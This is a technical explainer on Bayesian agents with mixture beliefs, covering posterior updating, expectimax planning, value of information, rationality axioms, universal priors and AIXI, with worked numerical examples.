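# Bayesian agents with mixture beliefs: how they act, learn and bet

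## Environments, policies and weighted beliefs

A Bayesian agent with mixture beliefs is a decision-maker that does not know which of several possible environments it is in. It assigns each environment a probability and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the probability-weighted average of them all. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities as evidence arrives. Decision theory and the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of how to learn behaviour from rewards) both use such agents as a standard for choosing well in an unknown environment, ignoring the computation required. The same mathematics describes gamblers whose wealth depends on their forecasts, and an agent that acts for several parties who disagree about the facts.

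### The loop of action and percept

In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

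A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far:

h = a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜeₜ

An environment, written ν (the Greek letter nu), is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept e, given everything that has happened and the action a just taken:

ν(e | h, a)

A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history:

π(a | h)

An environment's probabilities may depend on the whole history, so the definition covers a slot machine with fixed odds, a maze, and an opponent who remembers a bluff from forty hands ago. Much of reinforcement learning works with a narrower class, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The only restriction in the definition used here is that an action has no effect on earlier percepts. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) write this as a condition on the probabilities in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*.

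The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected sum of future rewards for an agent that follows π there. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so many authors multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten cycles later counts about a third as much. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie in that range. Veness and colleagues, among others, instead add up the rewards to a fixed horizon. In both cases, an agent partway through its life takes the expectation given its history so far and counts only future rewards.

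A policy and an environment together fix how probable each history is. Every cycle contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, collect these factors into two separate products. Let π(h) stand for the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in h. Let ν(h) stand for the product of the environment's probabilities for the percepts in h, with the actions held fixed. Then

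probability of h = π(h) × ν(h)

### The mixture and its predictions

An agent that knows its environment only has to find the policy with the highest value. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, gives blackjack as a case where this is possible and driving a car as a case where it is not, since nobody can write down the true probabilities of the road. The Bayesian approach replaces the unknown environment with an average. It starts from a list of candidates, finite or countably infinite, and gives each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, with all the weights adding up to one. The mixture ξ (the Greek letter xi) is

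ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) ν(h)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The prior weight expresses how strongly the agent believes, before any percepts, that ν is the environment it is in.

The mixture is itself an environment as defined above. Veness and colleagues prove this by noting that the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up correctly for every candidate, and so also for a weighted sum of candidates. Every method for planning in a known environment therefore works for the mixture too. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value V(π, ξ), and an agent can find it by expectimax, a look-ahead calculation that alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions.

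To predict the next percept, the agent divides the mixture's probability for the longer history by its probability for the history so far. Each candidate's probability for the longer history is ν(h) × ν(e | h, a), so

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν) ν(h) ν(e | h, a) / ξ(h)

The quantity w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h) is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for the probability of ν after the history h. This is the posterior weight, w(ν | h). Substituting it in gives

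ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a)

The mixture's prediction is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by the agent's current belief in each candidate. The prior weights affect this prediction only through the posterior weights. An agent that kept using its prior weights would not learn which candidates predict better.

The agent can update its weights after each percept without going back over the whole history. It multiplies each weight by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), the ratio of the probability the candidate gave the percept to the probability the mixture gave it. A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

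An agent faces a machine with two levers and considers two candidate environments, A and B. The left lever pays one coin with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. The right lever pays one coin with probability 0.5 under both. The agent starts with weight 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B, so the mixture's probability that the left lever pays on the first pull is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. The agent pulls left and the machine pays. The weight of A becomes 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.45 = 0.5, and the weight of B becomes 0.75 × 0.3 / 0.45 = 0.5. The agent pulls left again and gets nothing, an outcome with probability 0.1 under A, 0.7 under B and 0.4 under the mixture.

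| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability that left pays next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| After a payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After a payment, then nothing | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

Both candidates keep positive weight, because each gave some probability to what happened. If a candidate is deterministic, however, a single percept that contradicts it permanently reduces its weight to zero.

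### Why the agent's own choices are not evidence

In the lever example the agent pulled left twice, but only the payments affected the weights, not the pulls themselves. We can check this by applying Bayes' rule to the full probability of the history, including the policy. The posterior weight of ν is w(ν) π(h) ν(h), divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. The factor π(h) appears in every term and cancels. As *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) points out, the posterior does not depend on the policy, provided the policy gives the actions in the history a probability above zero.

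The agent's actions still determine which evidence it sees. Pulling the right lever would have left the weights unchanged whatever the outcome, because A and B assign the same probabilities to that lever's outcomes.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent that treats its own choices as evidence can become certain without learning anything. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. A probabilistic model describes an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens the right box, so the expert's choice of box 1 is excellent evidence that the prize is there. An agent then uses this model to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box probability one half, so the agent picks one at random. If it then updates on its pick as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the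 prize is in the box it picked. The mistake is to include the probability of the action given the prize's location in the update, because the agent's action, unlike the expert's, doesn't depend on where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues remove this term by treating the action as an intervention from outside the model, which returns the probability to one half.

The mixture agent avoids the mistake because its candidate environments contain no probabilities for actions. This assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, which is accurate enough for a program that plays chess but less so for a robot whose computer is part of the world it acts on. If some candidates linked the agent's decisions to the rest of the world, for instance because another agent ran the same program, the policy factor would differ between candidates and would no longer cancel. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues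 (2025) study agents whose own actions do become evidence for them in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

### The dominance inequality

The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative. Dropping all the terms but one can only make the sum smaller, so for every candidate ν and every history h

ξ(h) ≥ w(ν) ν(h)

In the lever example, the mixture's probability for a payment followed by nothing is 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. Candidate B's probability for this outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and multiplying by its weight of 0.75 gives 0.1575, which is less than 0.18. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by π(h) gives the same inequality for the full probabilities of histories, under any policy.

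This fact matters because w(ν) stays the same as the history grows. If we measure a forecaster's total error as the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's error exceeds ν's by at most the logarithm of 1/w(ν). For a candidate with a prior weight of one in a thousand, that limit is about ten bits over the entire future. Most later theorems about mixture agents rest on this inequality.

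### Mixtures, randomised policies and random environments

Probabilities enter the model in three places that are easy to confuse, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 means something different in each. For a weight w(ν), it means the agent does not know which environment it is in. For ν(e | h, a), it means the environment itself is random, even for someone who knows it perfectly. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter call the first uncertainty and the second noise in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. For π(a | h), it means the agent chooses its action at random, which has no bearing on what it believes.

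Evidence reduces uncertainty about which candidate is true, but not the noise within a candidate. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two candidates, a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails. It gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss, just as a fair coin would. If that toss comes up heads, the mixture gives heads a probability of one on every later toss, while the fair coin's probability stays at one half. Most mixtures contain both uncertainty and noise, as the two levers do. The demonstration program *AIXIjs* (2017) handles the two separately when it simulates a percept. It first draws a candidate at random by posterior weight, then draws a percept from that candidate.

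A probability distribution over deterministic environments can be read as real chance in the world or as ignorance about a world without chance. The distinction matters for learning, but not for calculating expected rewards. Hutter notes both readings in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and says that the choice between them changes nothing in the rest of the paper.

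At least one policy of highest value is always deterministic, so a Bayes-optimal agent can choose a single action after each history, even when it is uncertain which of many candidate environments it is in.

### The assumption that the truth is among the candidates

Theorems about mixture agents usually assume that the true environment, written μ, is one of the candidates and so has positive prior weight. Hutter's proofs about Bayes-mixtures make this assumption, and so does recent work such as *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026). Without this assumption, the dominance inequality still holds for every candidate, but it no longer directly relates the mixture to μ. An environment with prior weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the agent observes.

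How strong the assumption is depends on the list of candidates. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls it weak when the list is large enough, for example when it contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. For a short list, the assumption is strong. Suppose the left lever pays with probability 0.6, halfway between the probabilities under A and B. Each payment multiplies the odds of A against B by 3, and each failure divides them by 7. Ten typical pulls, with six payments and four failures, therefore cut the odds to less than a third of their previous value. After a few hundred pulls, the agent is almost certain of B and keeps predicting payment with a probability of about 0.3, even though the true probability is 0.6. Adding a candidate close to the truth would fix the predictions. For any candidate, Veness and colleagues bound the mixture's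 prediction error by a term that depends on the candidate's prior weight, plus a measure of how far the candidate is from μ.

### Origins

The model combines several older theories. It takes the rule of maximising expected utility from Bayesian decision theory, whose foundations include John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944. Richard Bellman extended the rule to long sequences of decisions in the 1950s. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff founded a theory of prediction that used a universal prior, which spreads belief over everything a program can generate. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* explains that decision theory solved the problem only for agents that know the true probabilities, as in backgammon, and Solomonoff's theory only for predictors that cannot influence what they predict, as in weather forecasting. In 2000, Marcus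 Hutter combined the two by replacing the known environment with a Solomonoff-style mixture, and the resulting agent became known as AIXI. The standard introduction today is the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024).

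## How a mixture of hypotheses picks an action

An agent considers two candidate environments, or hypotheses, and gives the first a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4. It can take three actions, with these rewards:

| | Reward under hypothesis 1 | Reward under hypothesis 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Action B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Action C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

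If the agent acts only once, its best choice under the mixture is C, because C does fairly well under both hypotheses, while A and B each risk earning nothing. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would never take C, because A is better under hypothesis 1 and B under hypothesis 2.

If the agent acts twice, it should start with A. The agent learns from A's reward which hypothesis is true, so it can collect a reward of 1 on the second step whatever happened on the first. Its expected total is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. Starting with B also reveals the true hypothesis, but the expected total is only 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. C gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing from it. It then faces the same one-step problem and takes C again, for a total of 1.4.

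### Expectimax on the mixture

The general method works backwards from the last cycle. Let Vₙ(h) be the highest expected sum of rewards the agent can get in its n remaining cycles after the history h. With no cycles left this is zero, and otherwise

Vₙ(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + Vₙ₋₁(hae)]

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e. The first factor is the mixture's prediction, which uses the posterior weights, and r is the reward in e. The last term is the value of carrying on from the longer history hae, at which point the posterior weights have already changed in response to e. The sum averages over what the agent cannot control, and the maximum picks the best of what it can. The agent takes the maximising action, receives an actual percept, and repeats the calculation from there.

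Writing out every step for a horizon of m cycles gives the expression in Hutter's paper on Bayes-mixtures:

max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

Each maximum is over one action, and the sum after it is over the percept that follows. The maxima and sums must stay in time order, so that each action can depend on earlier percepts but not on later ones. In the example, the correct order gives 1.6. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would do best by choosing C twice, which gives 1.4, and an agent that learned the true hypothesis before acting would get 2.

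Another way to describe the same calculation is to treat the agent's belief as part of the problem's state. Actions then change both the belief and the world, and ordinary planning methods apply to the enlarged problem, which is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates this with a racing game in which the driver does not know how slippery the track is. The best policy includes driving and braking a few times to find out, even though this makes the first race slower.

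### Value is linear for a fixed policy and convex for the best one

Hutter proves two facts about mixtures that later results use repeatedly. The first is that the value of a fixed policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

Let R(h) be the total reward in a complete history h. The value of a policy π in any environment ν is the sum of π(h) ν(h) R(h) over all complete histories. Replacing ν(h) with the mixture ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) ν(h) and changing the order of the two sums shows that the value of π in ξ is the sum of its values in each ν, weighted by w(ν).

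A fixed policy can still react to percepts. For example, the policy "take A, then repeat A if it gave a reward and switch to B if it did not" earns 2 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2. Its weighted average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the value found above.

The second fact concerns the highest value that any policy can reach in an environment, written V*. It is convex, which here means that

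V*(ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) V*(ν)

The optimal value of a mixture, V*(ξ), is at most the weighted average of the optimal values of its hypotheses, Σ w(ν) V*(ν). To prove this, let π be the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ. Then V*(ξ) = V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) by linearity, and each V(π, ν) is at most V*(ν) because no policy can beat the best one for ν.

The right-hand side is the average reward of informed agents, each of which knows its environment and uses the best policy for it. Planning on the mixture can equal that average but never exceed it. In the example, the informed agents average 1 over one cycle, and the mixture agent expects 0.7. Over two cycles, the figures are 2 and 1.6. For any n above one, the mixture agent starts with A and expects n − 0.4 over n cycles. The loss stays at 0.4 as n grows because a single action is enough to identify the environment and no mistake is permanent.

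Let p be the weight of hypothesis 1. A graph of value against p shows the convexity. Each policy's value is linear in p, so its graph is a straight line, and the best value at each p is given by the highest line. With one cycle left, the best value falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.7 at p = 0.3. It stays at 0.7 between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, where C is the best action, and then rises back to 1 at p = 1.

### The value of information

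A percept can move p up or down, but the agent's expectation of the new p always equals the old p. In the example, A moves p from 0.6 to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.6. The best one-cycle value is a convex function of p, so its expected value after the percept is at least its value before. Here it is 1 at both p = 0 and p = 1 but 0.7 at p = 0.6, so learning the truth raises the value of the second cycle by 0.3. Taking A instead of C loses 0.1 in the first cycle, so the net gain is 0.2.

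Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, define the value of information as the best value when the agent reacts to its observations minus the best value when it ignores them. In the example, this is 1.6 − 1.4, again 0.2. They trace the idea to Howard's 1966 work and use the convexity argument to show that the value of information is never negative.

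The value of information can be zero even when a percept changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent has one cycle left and a percept would move p from 0.6 to either 0.5 or 0.65, C remains the best action either way, so the percept has no value. For this reason, Laouar and colleagues argue that reduction in uncertainty is a poor substitute for the value of information.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out a case with infinitely many hypotheses. An agent has three pulls on two slot-machine arms. It knows that one arm pays 1 with probability 1/2, but it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for the other. Both arms therefore have the same expected reward on the first pull. If the agent tries the unknown arm and it pays, the arm's estimated probability of paying rises to 2/3, and the agent does best to stay with it. If the arm doesn't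 pay, the estimate drops to 1/3, and the agent does best to switch to the known arm. Trying the unknown arm first gives an expected total reward of 5/3, compared with 3/2 for always pulling the known arm. The ordinary expectimax calculation produces this advantage of 1/6 without any added bonus for exploring.

### Four ways to act on the same beliefs

Averaging rewards is one way to turn weighted hypotheses into an action. An agent could instead act on the most likely hypothesis. It could hold a weighted vote, adding each hypothesis's weight to the action that is best under it and taking the action with the highest total. Or it could draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its weight, and act as if it were true. This last rule is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by Thompson.

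| Rule | First action | Expected reward, one cycle | Expected reward, two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest hypothesis | A | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Weighted vote | A | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sampled hypothesis | A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| Highest weighted average | C for one cycle, A for two | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The first two rules always agree when there are only two hypotheses, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with A best under the first hypothesis and B best under the other two. Following the likeliest hypothesis gives A, but a weighted vote gives B, by 0.6 to 0.4. Neither rule accounts for how much better one action is than another. If C had a payoff of 0.99 under both hypotheses in the original example, it would still get no votes.

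Sampling has the same weakness and adds randomness to it. Matching choices to beliefs makes sense for a gambler who can divide a stake among several outcomes, but here it only lowers the expected reward of a single choice. The figure of 1.52 assumes that the agent draws a new hypothesis in every cycle. In Aslanides and colleagues' version, the agent keeps each draw for a long stretch before drawing again. An agent that kept its first draw for both cycles would expect only 1.04. Aslanides and colleagues also describe an agent that acts on one hypothesis, chosen for its simplicity and its fit with the history, until a percept contradicts it.

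With two cycles, the first two rules match the weighted average only because the action they favour happens to be informative. Suppose the wrong choice between A and B gives a reward of −5 instead of 0, and a new action D gives 0.5 under both hypotheses and reveals which is true. Starting with D is now worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, compared with 1.4 for C twice and −0.4 for starting with A, so the agent that maximises the weighted average starts with D. The other three rules never take D, because it is worse than C under each hypothesis. An agent that already knew the truth would have no reason to take D, so rules that imitate informed agents miss actions whose only advantage is the information they reveal.

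Thompson sampling may still be the better choice over a long life. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that its value approaches the best achievable, which is not guaranteed in general for the mixture agent.

### Why average at all?

The usual justification is that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were averaging. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities of events as given and set out four conditions on preferences: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and maximised expected utility. Leonard Savage later derived both the utilities and the probabilities from preferences.

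In reinforcement learning the rewards are given and the probabilities are missing. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, therefore derive the probabilities alone. Their agent faces contracts, each of which lists a reward, positive or negative, for every possible outcome. They require four things:

1. The agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
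2. A contract is acceptable exactly when its reverse, with all gains and losses swapped, is rejectable.
3. Multiples and sums of acceptable contracts are acceptable.
4. A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and one that is certain to lose is not.

It follows that there is exactly one set of probabilities such that the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. The proof treats each contract as a point in space. The third condition makes the acceptable contracts a convex region, and the second makes the rejectable ones its mirror image. The first ensures that the two regions fill the space, so the boundary between them must be a flat surface through the origin. The probabilities are the coefficients in the equation of that surface, scaled to add up to one. The fourth condition keeps them from being negative.

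The three-action example shows how choices reveal probabilities. Switching from A to C loses 0.3 under hypothesis 1 and gains 0.7 under hypothesis 2. An agent that prefers C to A therefore acts as if p, the probability of hypothesis 1, were at most 0.7. If it also prefers C to B, it acts as if p were at least 0.3. Choices between bets with other payoffs narrow the range until only one value is left.

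Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to sequences of actions by treating a whole policy as one choice made at the start. Each policy π then amounts to a contract that yields V(π, ν) if ν is the true environment. The agent picks the policy with the highest Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), which by linearity is the Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture.

The argument assumes that a sum of rewards captures the agent's goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) finds the further conditions on preferences that make this true. The argument also depends heavily on the agent having an opinion about every contract. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent with a single task may not need probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two equally good and equally priced pizza companies only needs to believe that one is more often on time.

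The axioms don't determine which weights to use, since any weights satisfy them. An agent with absurd weights can be consistent and still earn very little in the true environment. Averaging is optimal only relative to the prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that other agents may earn more than AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior.

### The objection that ignorance is not risk

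Expectimax uses a weight of 0.6 in the same way whether it comes from long records or from a guess, but many people treat the two differently. In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because avoiding that urn when betting on red implies a probability below one half, and avoiding it when betting on black implies one above one half.

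Sunehag and Hutter accept that expected utility describes human behaviour badly, but defend it as a principle for designing agents. Advocates of imprecise probability also object to it as a design principle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains their view that an agent may know too little to justify any single probability distribution. On this view, the agent should then keep a set of distributions, called a credal set, and it needs a rule for using that set to choose an action, such as judging each action by its worst case.

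The dispute is largely about the second of the four axioms. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) weaken this axiom so that an agent may accept either side of the same bet. The agent then behaves as if it had a set of priors and judged each option by that option's most favourable prior. If the weight of hypothesis 1 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, this optimistic agent would value A at 0.8 and prefer it to C even with one cycle left. Sunehag and Hutter respond to the objection that accepting both sides of a bet loses money by saying that the agent takes only one bet at a time. They add that when only those who accept a bet can see its outcome, an agent learns by being willing to accept.

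The objection is strongest for a single choice. Over several cycles, the mixture agent distinguishes ignorance from risk, because evidence reduces only ignorance. Suppose a new toss of a biased coin decided in each cycle whether A or B gave the reward, with probability 0.6 for A. The one-cycle values would be the same as before, but trying A would reveal nothing about the next cycle. The best expected total for two cycles would fall from 1.6 to 1.4, and the agent would choose C both times.

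### The cost of exact planning

Expectimax considers every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. With 3 actions and 3 possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of histories by 9. There are 81 histories after two cycles, about 3.5 billion after ten, and about 12 billion billion after twenty. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) calls the time this takes "unacceptable for all but tiny values" of the horizon. The agent must also compute a probability for every branch from the mixture, which may contain many candidates.

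Special structure can reduce the computation. In Garrido-Merchán's problem, the agent's belief depends only on how often the unknown arm has paid and failed. Ten pulls allow about a million histories but only 66 such pairs of counts. When there is no such structure, planners usually sample the possible percepts instead of examining them all. Laouar and colleagues reduce computation by ignoring observations wherever the value of information falls below a chosen threshold, and they prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to that threshold.

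Other shortcuts can remove the reason to explore. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common method that holds the belief fixed while planning and updates it only after acting. In the three-action example, an agent using this method takes C, learns nothing, and takes C again in every later cycle. Over 100 cycles it earns 70, whereas exact planning has an expected total of 99.6. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly but looks only one cycle ahead also takes C every time. Sunehag and Hutter point to this danger in practical versions of AIXI, whose search covers a far shorter period than the agent's life. They note that Veness and colleagues dealt with it by adding random exploratory moves.

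## Priors over all computable environments

A mixture agent with a short list of candidates can settle confidently on a wrong environment if the right one is missing. Hutter addresses this by building on Solomonoff's theory of prediction and including every environment that a computer program can describe. *From AGI to ASI* notes that this still assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. The assumption is widely accepted, though Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce. The agent does not need to assume, however, that its environment has fixed rules or that the latest observation contains everything relevant.

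### Environments that a program can approximate from below

A program approximates a number from below if it prints an endless series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the number. It may be impossible to tell how close the estimates are. One such number is the chance that a program made of random bits will eventually stop. A computer can run all programs side by side and add up the chances of those that have stopped so far. The total never decreases, and it approaches the right value. But no algorithm can calculate how much further the total will rise, because a program that has run for a trillion steps may yet stop.

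AIXI's candidates are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate in this way. They include every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision. A list that a computer can generate can't be limited to those because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can decide which programs yield complete probability distributions. The list also has to include programs that stop producing output after some histories. Such a program's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one, which makes it a semimeasure.

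Every program is a finite string of bits, so the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each can have a positive weight. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call any assignment of positive weights to all these environments a universal prior if the weights sum to at most one. They show that blending a universal mixture with any single environment from the class produces another universal mixture. So a prior can put 0.999 of its weight on one environment, spread the remaining 0.001 over all the others, and still be universal.

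### Shorter programs get larger weights

The usual choice of weights favours simple environments. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x. A universal machine can run any program written for any other machine, given a suitable interpreter. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a few instructions produce them. A million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the record of the tosses.

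For an environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints its number in the list of candidates. The prior weight is

w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The weights add up to at most one because the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another. If a fair coin decides each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, and no two programs can come up in the same series of tosses.

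These weights lead the agent to expect patterns to continue. Suppose one environment gives the same percept in every cycle, and another does so until cycle 1,000 and then changes. The second needs a longer description, say 15 bits longer, to specify when the change comes. Both environments predict the first 1,000 percepts perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights where it started, at 2^15, or about 33,000 to 1 against a change.

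Another way to build the prior is to feed the universal machine U with random bits. The machine reads the agent's actions and a stream of coin tosses, and prints percepts. The probability of a series of percepts is the chance that the tosses form a program p that prints them:

ξ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ) = Σ 2^−|p|

Here |p| is the length of p, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with e₁ … eₜ when the actions are a₁ … aₜ. Each program is a deterministic environment, and an environment with chance in it corresponds to a program that keeps reading tosses as it runs. The two constructions may give different numbers, but they agree to within a constant factor.

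The dominance inequality from the first section now means that the mixture's total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any candidate ν by at most K(ν). If the true environment has a 500-bit description, the mixture incurs at most 500 bits of additional error over its whole future.

### AIXI

AIXI is the policy that is optimal in a universal mixture. With a horizon of m cycles, its first action is the one that attains the first maximum in

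max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r₁ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^−|p|

This is the expectimax expression from the previous section, with ξ replaced by a sum over the programs that print e₁ … eₘ in response to a₁ … aₘ.

If several actions tie for the maximum, AIXI may take any of them, so more than one policy can fit the definition. An optimal policy exists when rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the discount factors have a finite sum. A designer has to supply only the stream of rewards, a discount scheme or horizon, and a universal machine.

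No program can compute AIXI, because its mixture can only be approximated from below and choosing an action means comparing two values that may be extremely close. AIXI therefore does not belong to its own class of candidate environments, which causes difficulties when one AIXI agent meets another.

### Changing the machine

The length of a program depends on the language. A universal machine U can run programs written for another machine V after reading an interpreter, so

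K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem. It makes the choice of machine fairly harmless for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a binary sequence that a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different machine changes this bound by a constant, however long the sequence. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the related defence that predictors built on different machines come to agree as data accumulate.

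The constant can still be large compared with the data available. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the theorem does not guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

Leike and Hutter show that no comparable theorem can hold for action. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 per cycle where it is, and a door leads either to a room that gives 1 per cycle or to a trap that gives 0 forever. On one machine, the description of the good room is one bit shorter, so the odds are 2 to 1 in its favour, the expected reward behind the door is 2/3 per cycle, and the agent goes through. On another machine, the description of the trap is one bit shorter, so the expected reward is 1/3 and the agent stays put. More data will not make the two agents agree, because the one that stays never sees what is behind the door. A predictor, by contrast, sees the next symbol whatever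 it predicted, so it corrects its errors.

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but in general it doesn't learn the consequences of actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter use this to build universal priors under which AIXI keeps following an arbitrary policy and, for finite lifetimes, others under which it is indifferent between all policies.

One response is to look for a natural machine that excludes such priors. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution that would rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal machine.

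### Missing probability as death

Semimeasure loss is the difference between the probability a semimeasure gives a history and the total probability it gives all the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with binary sequences. The empty sequence has probability 1, but a first symbol of 0 and a first symbol of 1 have probability 1/4 each, so half of the probability is lost at the first step. No more is lost after that, because the probabilities of each sequence's two continuations add up to the probability of the sequence itself.

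The missing half can naturally be interpreted as the probability that the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure of this kind corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the probability of stopping at a point equals the probability missing there. For an agent, the end of its percepts can be interpreted as death.

The usual definition of value counts only the rewards the agent receives, so ending has the same effect as moving to a state where every later reward is zero. Whether an agent avoids ending depends on the scale of rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than ending. Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that an agent seeks its own end if rewards lie between −1 and 0, because no outcome is then better. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting 1 from every reward would lower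 the value of all policies equally, so the agent's choices would stay the same.

Leike and Hutter regard the semimeasure as mainly a technical device and say that their results do not depend on its interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter found that the interpretation matters once an agent can have goals other than maximizing a sum of rewards.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The missing probability comes from programs that stop making predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these programs stop when an agent would die. They therefore consider interpreting the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, it belongs to the continuations of a history, but the agent does not know how to divide it among them. A semimeasure then represents a credal set, which contains every ordinary distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

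To evaluate a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of taking averages when probabilities do not add up. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

The integrand is the probability that the semimeasure gives to utilities of at least b. The integral equals the usual expected value for an ordinary distribution. For a semimeasure, it equals the lowest expected utility among the distributions in the credal set, so the missing probability always goes to the worst continuation.

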